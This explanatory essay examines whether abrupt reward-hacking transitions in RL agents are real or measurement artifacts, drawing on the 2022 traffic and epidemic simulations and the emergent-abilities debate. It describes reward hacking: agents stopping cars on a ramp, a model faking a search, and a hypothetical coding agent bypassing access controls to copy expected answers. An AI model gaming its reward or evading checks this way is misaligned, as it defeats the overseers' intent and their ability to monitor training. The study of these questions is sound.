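# Are sharp transitions in reward hacking real or artifacts of measurement?

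## What the dispute is about

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act, scoring what it does and making high-scoring actions more likely. Reward hacking happens when the agent raises its score in ways that the people who designed the score did not want. In 2022 Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt reported that some simulated agents switched to such behavior abruptly as they became more capable. A sudden switch is a worse problem for anyone supervising training than a slow drift, so it matters whether the agents' behavior really changed abruptly or only appeared to because of how researchers measured it.

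Suppose a phone company trains a chatbot to handle complaints and gives it a point whenever a customer leaves the chat within five minutes. The chatbot's policy is its rule for choosing replies, in practice a set of probabilities over everything it might write next. The points are the proxy reward, the score that training increases. The true reward is what the company actually wants, the number of problems solved. The company could count these by phoning customers a week later, but the count isn't used in training. At first both rewards rise, since solving a problem usually ends the chat. Then the chatbot produces a reply like "your line will reset overnight, no need to stay connected", which ends chats quickly without fixing anything. Training makes this reply more common, so the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls. The hack rate is the share of chats that end with this kind of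 reply.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) defines a proxy as hackable if, for some pair of policies, the one with the higher expected proxy reward has the lower expected true reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) use this definition in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a mostly theoretical study of training in which an automatic checker gives the reward. The definition applies whether an agent takes one training step or a million to get from one policy to the other. The 2022 paper also warns, citing Pan and colleagues, that reward hacking can occur suddenly. The reason to doubt that such transitions are real comes from research on language models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the apparently sudden appearance of abilities in larger models was mostly due to how they were scored.

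### Three claims in one phrase

"Sharp transition" can mean that the measured curve is steep, changing a lot over a small change in model size, training time or optimization pressure (how hard training pushes the policy toward proxy reward). It can also mean that the policy has changed in kind, with the agent doing something it did not do before, or that the change could not be predicted from earlier measurements. People tend to assert all three at once, but any one can be true without the other two.

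A change can be steep without being new or unexpected. The chatbot might have used its brush-off from the first day, starting in 2% of chats, while an engineer plotted the slow increase for weeks. If the rate then goes from 20% to 80% over a weekend of training, the curve is steep, but the behavior is old and the engineer may have predicted the jump. A change in kind can be slow and visible. The chatbot might come up with a new trick, such as offering a callback that never comes, which spreads from 1% of chats to 60% over six months while everyone watches. A change can also arrive without warning and be neither steep nor new. The old brush-off could stay at 2% for a year and then gain a percentage point a month. Wei makes this last point about language models in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, arguing that even if a curve would turn out smooth with enough measurements, extrapolating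 its flat early part would not have predicted the rise.

Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when hacking will take over a training run, bears on the claim about warning. It reports that a policy that starts with more hacking does not necessarily reach takeover sooner, and that the same starting policy reaches it at very different times if the learning rate or the order of the training tasks changes. The initial hack rate alone is therefore not enough to predict the timing, and this would be true whether the later rise was steep or gradual.

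A plot of a score against time, however steep, is not enough to show a change in kind. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) distinguishes jumps that a metric creates from jumps that reflect a new mechanism inside the network. To show the second kind, Zhao asks that researchers be able to remove the ability by disabling some internal component and bring it back by restoring that component.

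### How gradual change can look like a jump

The simplest way to make gradual improvement look sudden is to apply a cutoff to a smooth quantity. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) uses the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. Suppose the athlete's jumps vary around their average height with a standard deviation of 2 centimeters. If the average rises by about an eighth, from 94 to 106 centimeters, the share of jumps that clear the hurdle rises from about 0.1% to 99.9%. Most of that increase happens between 98 centimeters, where 16% of jumps clear it, and 102 centimeters, where 84% do.

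Researchers also use cutoffs to date the onset of reward hacking. *SimHack* defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts are hacks. If the hack rate rose from zero by one percentage point every ten steps, onset would be step 500, even though the rate rose no faster then than before. Onset dates defined this way are useful for comparing runs, but they don't show that the hack rate jumped.

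A score that requires every step of a task to succeed makes gradual improvement look abrupt in much the same way. Say a task has 20 steps, the score is 1 only if all 20 succeed, and the steps succeed independently. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the whole task succeeds 1.2% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time, at 95% it succeeds 36%, and at 99% it succeeds 82%. Over the same range, the average number of failed steps falls from 4 to 2 to 1 to 0.2, with no sharp transition. Schaeffer and colleagues use the same formula, the per-step probability raised to the power of the number of steps, for tasks like adding long numbers, where every digit has to be right.

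Measurements taken too far apart can make a gradual change look like a jump, even when the score is a good one. Suppose the hack rate climbs from 1% to 99% over 400 training steps, and the team saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model, every 500 steps. One checkpoint can then show a rate of 1% and the next a rate above 99%. Saving every 50 steps would have given about eight readings during the climb. Model size is harder to sample finely than training time, because each extra point means training another model. Wei notes that Google's PaLM language models came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each size is about eight times the one before, so a large but smooth change could happen between two sizes and look like a jump.

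Finally, the behavior may be too rare to appear in the sample. If a chatbot hacks once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 100 attempts will show no hacks 99% of the time. The test would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Suppose the rate then grows tenfold each month of training, from 1 in 10,000 in the first month to 1 in 10 in the fourth. A monthly test of 100 attempts will typically find no hacks in the first two months, perhaps one in the third, and about ten in the fourth.

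In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) define a test's resolution as the smallest difference in probability it can detect. To improve it, they sampled answers from small language models until an answer passed, stopping after about 100,000 tries, and calculated the success rate by dividing passes by tries. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 tries, and the rate rose steadily with model size.

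Log-odds show this kind of early growth, which percentages hide even when the sample is large enough to detect it. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). They are zero at 50%, negative below that and positive above it, and each tenfold increase in the rate of a rare behavior adds about 2.3.

| Hack rate | Log-odds | Expected hacks in 100 attempts | Chance that 100 attempts show none |
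|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −9.2 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.1% | −6.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1% | −4.6 | 1 | 37% |
| 10% | −2.2 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 50% | 0 | 50 | practically zero |

Moya and colleagues use log-odds to describe how hacking grows in training. If q is the hacked share, meaning the fraction of checker-accepted responses that are wrong, then q changes q(1−q) times as fast as its log-odds. This follows from calculus and holds for any probability, including the hack rate. The factor q(1−q) is about 0.0001 when q is 1 in 10,000, and 0.25 when q is one half. So if training adds the same amount to the log-odds at every step, the percentage rises about 2,500 times as fast at one half as at 1 in 10,000. With 0.02 added per step, the share takes about 350 steps to get from 0.01% to 10%, and about 220 more to get from 10% to 90%. This growth is a straight line on a log-odds plot, but on a percentage plot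 it looks like a long flat stretch followed by a sharp rise.

Real training need not be that steady. In the model of Moya and colleagues, one of the two terms that drive the log-odds grows with the hacked share, other things equal, so hacking can reinforce itself and the line can curve upward. That makes the log-odds plot a useful test, because a sharp bend in it needs some explanation beyond the choice of scale. The plot doesn't solve the problem of small samples, though, since zero hacks in 100 attempts gives log-odds of minus infinity, whatever the true rate was.

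### When the harm itself is sudden

A jump can be real even when a cutoff or a product lies behind it. Suppose a coding agent can cheat only by completing 20 steps, including finding the file with the expected answers, getting past its access controls and copying the answers into its own program, and any slip ruins the attempt. By the same arithmetic as before, raising per-step reliability from 80% to 99% raises the share of attempts that succeed from 1.2% to 82%. Here the multiplication comes from the task itself, so a researcher who counted completed steps instead would get a smoother curve, but just as many programs would be corrupted.

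In a contrasting case, a phone company's dashboard turns red when fewer than 70% of customers are satisfied. If satisfaction slips from 71% to 69%, the display changes completely, though only two more customers in every hundred are unhappy. This jump is entirely an artifact, since nothing outside the dashboard changed abruptly. We can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the intermediate states had intermediate consequences. Completing nineteen steps out of twenty does the code's owners no harm, whereas a satisfaction rate of 69% is only slightly worse than one of 71%.

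Wei defends all-or-nothing scores by arguing that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 measures something nobody asked for. Windows on Theory similarly argues that long chains of reasoning really do fail if one link fails. Both arguments seem right about steepness, but they do not establish a change in kind, since the agent in the coding example may have only become a little more reliable at each step. They also do not rule out warning, because someone who knew the 20 steps and tracked each of them could have seen the rise coming. But, as Windows on Theory also points out, people often cannot break a complex task into its parts before they have solved it. This is presumably harder still for exploits, most of which designers never think of. Hu and colleagues avoid the dispute over scoring by keeping the all-or-nothing score and sampling far more heavily, which gives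 early readings of the quantity people care about.

How well developers can forecast and monitor reward hacking depends on which account is right. If sudden transitions are mostly products of coarse measurement, larger samples and better scales will give early warning. If policies really do switch within a few steps, tests before the switch may show nothing, and developers will have to monitor all of training and be ready to stop it. Rare behavior is already hard to forecast. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, replayed ChatGPT conversations through new models to forecast how they would misbehave. One target was "calculator hacking", a reward hack in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the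 rate after release was 35.2, an error that seems to come mainly from differences between the replay and the live product. Even a perfect replay of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Extrapolation can help. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each test query was to draw out a harmful answer, even when no sampled answer was harmful, and projected the risk from 900 queries to 90,000. For misuse, 86% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. However, they covered more queries to a fixed model, and a model in training keeps changing. When EleutherAI, a research group, tried to estimate exploit rates during training while the exploits were still rare, its early estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

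The obvious test is to rescore the policies from a reported reward-hacking transition, in the 2022 simulations or elsewhere, using continuous metrics, but no one appears to have published one. The closest study is *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains models on a reward with a deliberately injected bias and computes the average gap between the biased reward and a clean one at each step. That gap is a continuous metric, but the study uses it only to date the onset of hacking in its own runs and does not rescore policies from earlier work.

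Such a check is feasible. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of how language models learn syntax during training, tests in an appendix whether the transition it reports is an artifact of thresholding. One of its scores records whether the model's attention, the weight it gives to each of the other words, is highest on the grammatically correct word. The appendix replaces this score with the attention weight on that word, which is continuous. It also replaces a second score, based on right and wrong answers about grammar, with the relative probability of the right answer. The transition remains clear on both continuous measures.

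## Traffic, epidemic and glucose simulations: the 2022 claim of phase transitions

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents in four simulated environments. They tested nine proxy rewards, tracked the true reward alongside each, and made the agents more capable, mainly by giving them larger neural networks. In five cases the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those the fall looked sudden, and Pan and colleagues labeled it a phase transition.

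### Four environments and nine flawed rewards

In the traffic environment, most cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and brake when they get too close to the car in front. The agent sets the acceleration of the few remaining cars. It receives the position and speed of each of its cars and of the cars directly ahead and behind. In one version, a ramp joins a highway. In another, one to four of the agent's cars and 10 to 20 human-like ones pass through a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one.

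The epidemic environment simulates COVID-19 in a population modeled on Austin, Texas. Each day the agent receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions on a five-level scale. In the glucose environment, the agent treats a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes it receives the past four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and sets the next dose. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river and shooting enemies, which the agent plays from screen pixels.

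Pan and colleagues sort the flaws in their proxies into three types. A misweighted proxy measures the right things but gives one of them too much or too little weight, such as penalizing hard acceleration less than the designers would like. An ontological error replaces the goal with something that seems to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of commute time. A proxy with a scope error measures too small an area, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

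| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Type | True reward fell? | Marked as a transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
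| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalizes jerky movement too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Rewards low health risk instead of low cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Three of the four transitions come from the traffic simulator, so the four are not independent findings. For glucose, the original paper's summary table lists low health risk as the objective, but in the paper's text, health risk is the proxy and the patient's expected costs are the true reward. The table above follows the text.

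### What "more capable" meant

Pan and colleagues define an agent's optimization power as the range of policies it can effectively search. They varied this in four ways, but only the experiments on model size cover all nine proxies. Each agent had two networks of equal size, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The researchers changed the width and depth of both networks, which varied the parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

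Pan and colleagues tested the other three kinds of capability on one proxy each, as a check. In Riverraid, they trained the agent for more steps. In the traffic environment, they rounded the cars' accelerations to multiples of a fixed number, then made that number smaller to give the agent finer control. In the epidemic environment, they raised the rate of random testing, which gave the agent less noisy information about infections. An earlier workshop version of the paper already claimed phase transitions but listed only three kinds of capability, leaving out training time. The evidence on training time, which matters most to anyone watching a single training run, was therefore added later and comes from one game.

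### The car that stops merging

The clearest of the four transitions occurs in the merging highway simulation. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Agents with smaller neural networks merge their cars onto the highway, which slows the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks keep their cars stopped on the ramp. Highway traffic then flows freely, and average speed rises because the cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp. Average commute time also rises, because the stopped cars don't reach their destinations.

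Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, each with a kilometer to go. If the ramp car merges, all 21 average 23 meters per second and take about 43 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 average 25 meters per second and take 40 seconds. The proxy, average speed, rises to 23.8 meters per second, counting the stopped car as zero. But if the stopped car stays on the ramp for the whole of a 270-second simulation, the average commute rises from about 43 seconds to 51.

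With only 10 cars on the highway, stopping would give an average speed of 22.7 meters per second, and merging would be the better choice. Waiting for a minute and then merging is a poor choice in either case, because the highway cars still have to slow down and the wait lowers the average speed. This is one reason the best policy for a proxy might switch from one extreme to the other.

### The epidemic policy and the gradual cases

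In the epidemic environment, the true reward balances public health, the economy and political cost, but the proxy leaves out political cost. The larger network imposes restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This scores well on the proxy because early action keeps both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But it also means strict rules when the public can see few signs of infection, which is politically costly.

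The two rewards do conflict here, but the change in behavior is less obvious than when the car stops merging. Both agents tighten and relax the same five levels of restrictions, and the larger one does it sooner. How much sooner could vary by any number of days, so if the political cost grows with each day of unpopular rules, a gradual shift in timing would produce a gradual loss. The drop may still have been steep, but the description of the two policies doesn't establish that there were no intermediate policies between them.

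In the glucose simulation, the decline was gradual. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues price an emergency-room visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units. At those prices, the larger networks' treatment cost more overall. Insulin use and the risk of a visit can both change gradually, and the researchers marked no transition here. This somewhat supports the phase transitions they marked elsewhere, because varying the network size evidently doesn't make every decline look like a jump.

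In Riverraid, when the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks generally flew better, lived longer and picked up more points by passing checkpoints, so the true reward rose along with the proxy. Some agents, however, found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock runs, which earns a high proxy reward. This new behavior looks like an exploit by any ordinary standard, but it does not appear in the summary table as a fall in true reward or as a transition, presumably because the table records the trend across network sizes and not what individual agents did.

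### How sudden were the drops?

Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism of emergent abilities does not apply directly here, because the true rewards are continuous metrics. Commute time, for instance, can rise by a second or by a minute, and it is plotted without being converted to a pass-or-fail score. The doubts about these transitions concern how the researchers identified them and how much data each curve is based on.

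Pan and colleagues drew a dashed red line where the fall in true reward looked sudden. They describe a transition as a critical threshold where the proxy reward rises rapidly and the true reward drops rapidly, but they don't say how rapid the change has to be or compare the drops with what a smooth curve would produce. The plots also use separate vertical scales for the proxy and true rewards, so how steep a drop looks depends partly on the axis range. The labels may still be right, but another reader of the same curves could reasonably have marked three transitions or five.

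The spacing of the network sizes limits how sharp a transition these experiments could have shown. The best guide to the number of sizes is a benchmark for detecting reward hacking that Pan and colleagues built from policies of varying size, with 10 to 23 policies per case. If these are the policies on the plots and their sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, neighboring networks differ in size by a factor of about 1.2 (23 policies over a hundredfold range) to 2.8 (10 policies over a ten-thousandfold range). At the wider spacing, a decline that took place over a doubling of network size could fall between two neighboring points.

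Neighboring networks also differ in more than size. Some are wider and others deeper, and Pan and colleagues note that a larger network does not always make a more capable agent. They took most training settings from each environment's original code, but not the learning rate. If they changed the learning rate between sizes, that could explain part of any difference between neighbors.

A bigger gap is that Pan and colleagues give no error bars and don't say how many times they trained each network. Suppose the chance that a training run ends with the car stopped on the ramp rises gradually, from 5% for the smallest network to 95% for the largest. If each size gets one run, every point on the plot will show either a car that merges or a car that doesn't, and the points could form a clean step by chance. Averaging 20 runs per size would show a slope instead. Merging and stopping would still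 be sharply different behaviors, but the network size at which agents appeared to switch between them would be mostly chance.

Later work with the same simulators gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained agents on the traffic proxy with five seeds per setting. Without any safeguard, the median true reward was about −57,400, compared with −2,300 for a policy that imitates human drivers. The standard deviation across seeds was only 3,500, so hacking was both severe and reliable at the network size they used. With one of the penalties they tried, for reaching situations that the imitation policy rarely reaches, the median was −1,340, better than the imitation policy's, but the standard deviation was 22,600.

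That combination nearly determines the individual results. If four runs scored about −1,340 and the fifth collapsed to −57,400, the standard deviation would be about 22,400. If two had collapsed, it would be about 27,500. So one of the five seeds probably produced full-blown hacking and the other four produced none, with every setting the same. This fits the idea that hacking in this simulator is a separate kind of policy that a run either finds or misses. It also means a curve with one run per size could show a jump in the wrong place, or several jumps.

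### Rollouts and the end of the episode

A rollout is one complete run of a trained policy through the simulation. In the detection benchmark, Pan and colleagues estimated each policy's true reward from 5 rollouts in traffic and 32 in the epidemic. They used 30 to measure the correlation between proxy and true rewards. They don't say how many they used for the curves on which they marked the transitions.

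Using only five rollouts would be unlikely to create a jump by itself. If the car stopped on the ramp in half of all runs, all five rollouts would have the same outcome only about 6% of the time, and otherwise their average would fall somewhere in between. But so few rollouts could make the drop seem to start later than it did. If the car stopped in 20% of runs, there would be a 33% chance that none of the five rollouts showed it, compared with less than 0.1% for 32 rollouts.

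The choice of checkpoint could matter more. For the correlation analysis, Pan and colleagues took the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward from each training run. If they did the same for the model-size curves, a policy that wavered between merging and stopping during training would be plotted only at the checkpoint where it exploited the proxy most, so its mixed behavior would look like consistent exploitation.

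The length of the simulation also limits the measured harm from a stopped car. Laidlaw and colleagues note that commutes on the blocked ramp can become arbitrarily long, but a simulation has to end. Traffic rollouts in the detection benchmark last 270 steps and epidemic rollouts last 200. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses similar limits of 300 and 192 steps, and 5,760 for glucose, which is 20 days of treatment.

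To see how the ceiling affects a curve, suppose the car on the ramp has the same chance of merging at every step, and that this chance falls tenfold each time the network grows by a certain factor.

| Chance of merging per step | Average wait with no time limit (steps) | Average wait in a 270-step simulation (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 100 | 93 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 237 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 266 |

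Without a time limit, the wait keeps growing and no point stands out, but with one it starts low, climbs quickly in the middle and levels off near 270. Plotted against network size, this looks like a shift from one stable state to another, even though the policy changed by the same factor at every step. The time limit did not cause the rise, and it made the total loss smaller. But because of the limit, a flat stretch after a marked transition is weak evidence that all the policies beyond that point behave alike. Pan and colleagues don't discuss this effect.

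The table also shows that a continuous metric can respond unevenly to gradual changes in behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues give a real example from the glucose simulator. They reverse the roles of the two rewards, so that the proxy favors saving money and the true reward is the patient's health. One of their policies chooses doses that are close to the reference policy's but slightly lower on the whole. Over a long simulation, these small differences add up and push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The true reward can therefore drop sharply even when the agent's moment-to-moment choices hardly change.

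### Why the other checks look gradual

Pan and colleagues found that more training, finer control and better information all lowered the true reward in the cases they tested, but they report no transitions for these changes. In Riverraid, the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, and then further training raised the proxy and lowered the true reward. The same misweighted proxy caused no fall in true reward when the researchers varied network size, so whether a proxy is safe can depend on which kind of capability is growing.

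The traffic and epidemic checks are more puzzling because they didn't show sudden transitions, even though they used two proxies that had produced them when model size varied: speed in place of commute time, and the epidemic reward without political cost. A policy prone to such transitions might be expected to show them however the agent improves. Finer control over the cars lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed roughly constant, and more testing in the epidemic simulation lowered the true reward slightly, again at a similar proxy reward.

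This does not refute the claim about model size, because the traffic check held the network fixed. If that network was already large enough to stop the cars on the ramp, finer control could only make a bad policy a little worse. Neither check quite shows reward hacking in the usual sense, since the agent gained little or no proxy reward for the harm it did. Both look more like drift among policies with about the same proxy reward. The checks do rule out a general rule that more capable agents hack suddenly. *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, a later essay by Steinhardt, describes the agents as showing emergent reward hacking with more training time, larger models and finer actions, a broader claim than the evidence for sudden change supports.

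### Did the behavior change in kind?

The best defense of the 2022 claim is Pan and colleagues' report that the policies typically changed in kind where the true reward dropped. In the traffic simulation, for example, parking a car on the ramp is hard to describe as an extreme form of merging. If the behavior did change in kind, objections about the number of model sizes tested or the scale of the axes matter less.

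This defense is fairly strong for the merging highway, where the uneven results across seeds in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments support it, but weaker for the other transitions. Pan and colleagues say they will describe the behavior at three of the transitions, but only two of the four examples they give, the merging highway and the epidemic, are transitions in their own table. They don't describe what changed when the proxy penalized lane changes too little or measured speed only near the merge.

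The published descriptions also compare a smaller network with a larger one, which is a good way to show that two policies differ but gives little information about the sizes between them. Pan and colleagues don't report a search for intermediate policies, such as one that merges in light traffic and stops in heavy traffic. Steinhardt's essay gives a reason to expect such policies. He argues that a model should start deceiving its supervisors once deception earns more reward on average, but concedes that the switch would be smoother in practice because the chance of success varies from one input to the next. Traffic also varies. In the invented example above, stopping beats merging with 20 cars on the highway and loses with 10, so an agent that could tell the difference would stop in the first case and merge in the second.

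The data may well have included policies halfway between merging and blocking. For the detection benchmark, one of the researchers compared each policy's true reward with that of the others and labeled the policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous. The benchmark left out the ambiguous policies, which makes sense because testing a detector requires clear right answers. But a halfway policy would probably have been labeled ambiguous, so the benchmark can't show whether there were any.

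The same benchmark's detectors make a measurement that could have helped. They compare an unknown policy with a trusted one, usually a small or medium-sized network, by measuring how much their action probabilities differ in the same situation. One measure, the Hellinger distance, is 0 when two policies give every action the same probability and 1 when they have no action in common. Suppose the trusted epidemic policy has a 10% chance of tightening restrictions on a given day. A policy with a 20% chance is at a distance of about 0.10 from it, and one with a 90% chance is at about 0.63. The detectors computed this distance on every day of each epidemic rollout and at every tenth step in traffic, then used either the average or the range.

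Plotting these distances against network size would show whether the policies themselves changed abruptly, without relying on the true reward. Pan and colleagues instead report how well the distances separate acceptable policies from problematic ones, and find that different detectors work best on different tasks. Such detectors would be useful because the correlation between the two rewards gave little warning of hacking. It was lower after training than at the start, but it mostly remained high even where hacking occurred, and was negative only on the merging highway. Laidlaw and colleagues found that in traffic, too, higher speeds go with shorter commutes when cars drive like humans, so a designer who checked the proxy against ordinary driving would have approved it.

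### Reanalysis and later use of the simulators

Pan and colleagues state that they released the benchmark data. A reanalysis would need the returns from individual rollouts, or the saved policies, at every network size, including the ambiguous cases, which are missing from the benchmark as they describe it. If each size had only one training run, rescoring could not show how much the results vary between runs.

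Other researchers have confirmed that agents hack these rewards, though mainly while testing ways to prevent it. Besides the work of Laidlaw and colleagues, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reuses the traffic and epidemic simulators, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators to test a method for repairing a flawed reward with human preferences. They found that the performance of several competing methods rose and fell as they added preferences, because small changes to a reward could produce large changes in the resulting policy's performance. This supports the idea that policies in these environments can change abruptly, although the cause here was a change in the reward, not in the agent's capability.

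Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' main plots would not show whether the transition is sharp in any case. The plots rescale the true reward so that 0 is the reference policy and 1 is a policy trained on the true reward, and they cut off everything below −1. Based on Laidlaw and colleagues' numbers for traffic, full hacking would score about −41 on this scale, so a policy only 3% of the way from the reference policy to full hacking would already be at the bottom of the plot. The uncut returns are in an appendix.

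No one seems to have repeated the model-size experiment or published a critique of the transition labels. The later projects show that the simulators still work and that running five seeds per setting is practical, so we would probably learn more by training new policies on either side of the model sizes labeled as transitions than by going back to the old policies.

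## The parallel dispute over emergent abilities in language models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described sudden gains in what language models can do, and was published the same year as Pan and colleagues' simulations. Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Performance stays close to random guessing up to some model size, then rises well above chance. Like Pan and colleagues, they called this a phase transition. They adapted their general definition of emergence from an essay by Steinhardt, a coauthor of the reward-hacking study.

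One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero below 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

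Wei and colleagues anticipated the objection that all-or-nothing scoring of long answers could make steady improvement look like a jump. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, they also measured the models' loss, which is low when a model gives the correct answer a high probability. The loss improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. But they considered the scoring explanation incomplete at best, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the score doesn't depend on getting a series of steps right. They also did not think an ability appears at a fixed model size. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not.

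### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

In a 2023 reply, Schaeffer and colleagues expressed the objection as a mathematical model. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose its average loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, following the power law loss = (c/N)^a, where c and a are positive constants. If the model gives the correct token probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p, so p = e^(−loss). If an answer has L tokens and each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p).

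| Chance that each token is right | 5-token answer fully right | 50-token answer fully right | Average wrong tokens out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 95% | 0.05 |

As with the 20-step task described earlier, the score for complete answers rises sharply while the number of errors falls steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that errors are independent is false, since a model that forgets to carry in an addition may get several digits wrong at once. They use it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

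The model fits at least one well-known case. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites three-digit addition as a striking example of a jump, with accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% at three model sizes. If each answer has three digits and each digit is correct independently of the others, the chance of getting a digit right is the cube root of the accuracy.

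| Parameters | Accuracy | Implied chance per digit | Implied loss per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% | 1.5 |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% | 0.84 |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% | 0.074 |

Increasing the model's size by a factor of 2.2 divides the loss by 1.8, and increasing it by a further factor of 13 divides the loss by 11. These three points lie close to a power law, with the loss falling almost in inverse proportion to size, though three points are too few to establish one. The improvement between 13 and 175 billion parameters therefore needs no special explanation.

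Answer length explains why accuracy rises late, after a long flat stretch, but not how steeply it rises. Since accuracy is e^(−L × loss), a longer answer has the same effect as a higher loss, which under the power law is the same as a smaller model. If loss is inversely proportional to size, a model must be 50 times as large to write 50 correct tokens as reliably as another model writes one. On a logarithmic size axis, the curve for long answers is therefore the curve for single tokens shifted to the right, with the same slope. The steepness depends on how fast the loss per token falls, which the reply assumes.

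### Changing the metric, adding data and making jumps to order

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the answers were four or five digits long, accuracy jumped as model size increased. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this measure, the models improved steadily with size.

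Next they kept accuracy as the score but generated more test questions. With the larger samples, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

Other model families were private, so the researchers used published BIG-Bench results for them. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergent abilities. In a list that Wei had labeled by hand, more than 92% of the claimed cases used either exact string match or a metric that gives a point when the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. That figure is informative only if those two metrics make up a much smaller share of all the results. The researchers also warn about multiple comparisons. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations, and a few would probably show a jump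 by chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored LaMDA's public outputs, replacing the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which is based on the squared errors in the model's probabilities. The jumps disappeared. The multiple-choice grade is 0 or 1 for each question, so a tiny change in probability can flip it. If the correct option's probability rises from 0.32 to 0.34 while its closest rival stays at 0.33, the question goes from wrong to right. But a cutoff on each question doesn't by itself explain a jump in the average, which requires many questions to flip at about the same model size. If MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions flipped at different sizes, the average would rise smoothly.

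Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the score jumped. In another experiment, networks gradually got better at classifying handwritten characters, but the improvement seemed sudden when the score required every character in a short sequence to be right. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the published jumps. The researchers say only that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages.

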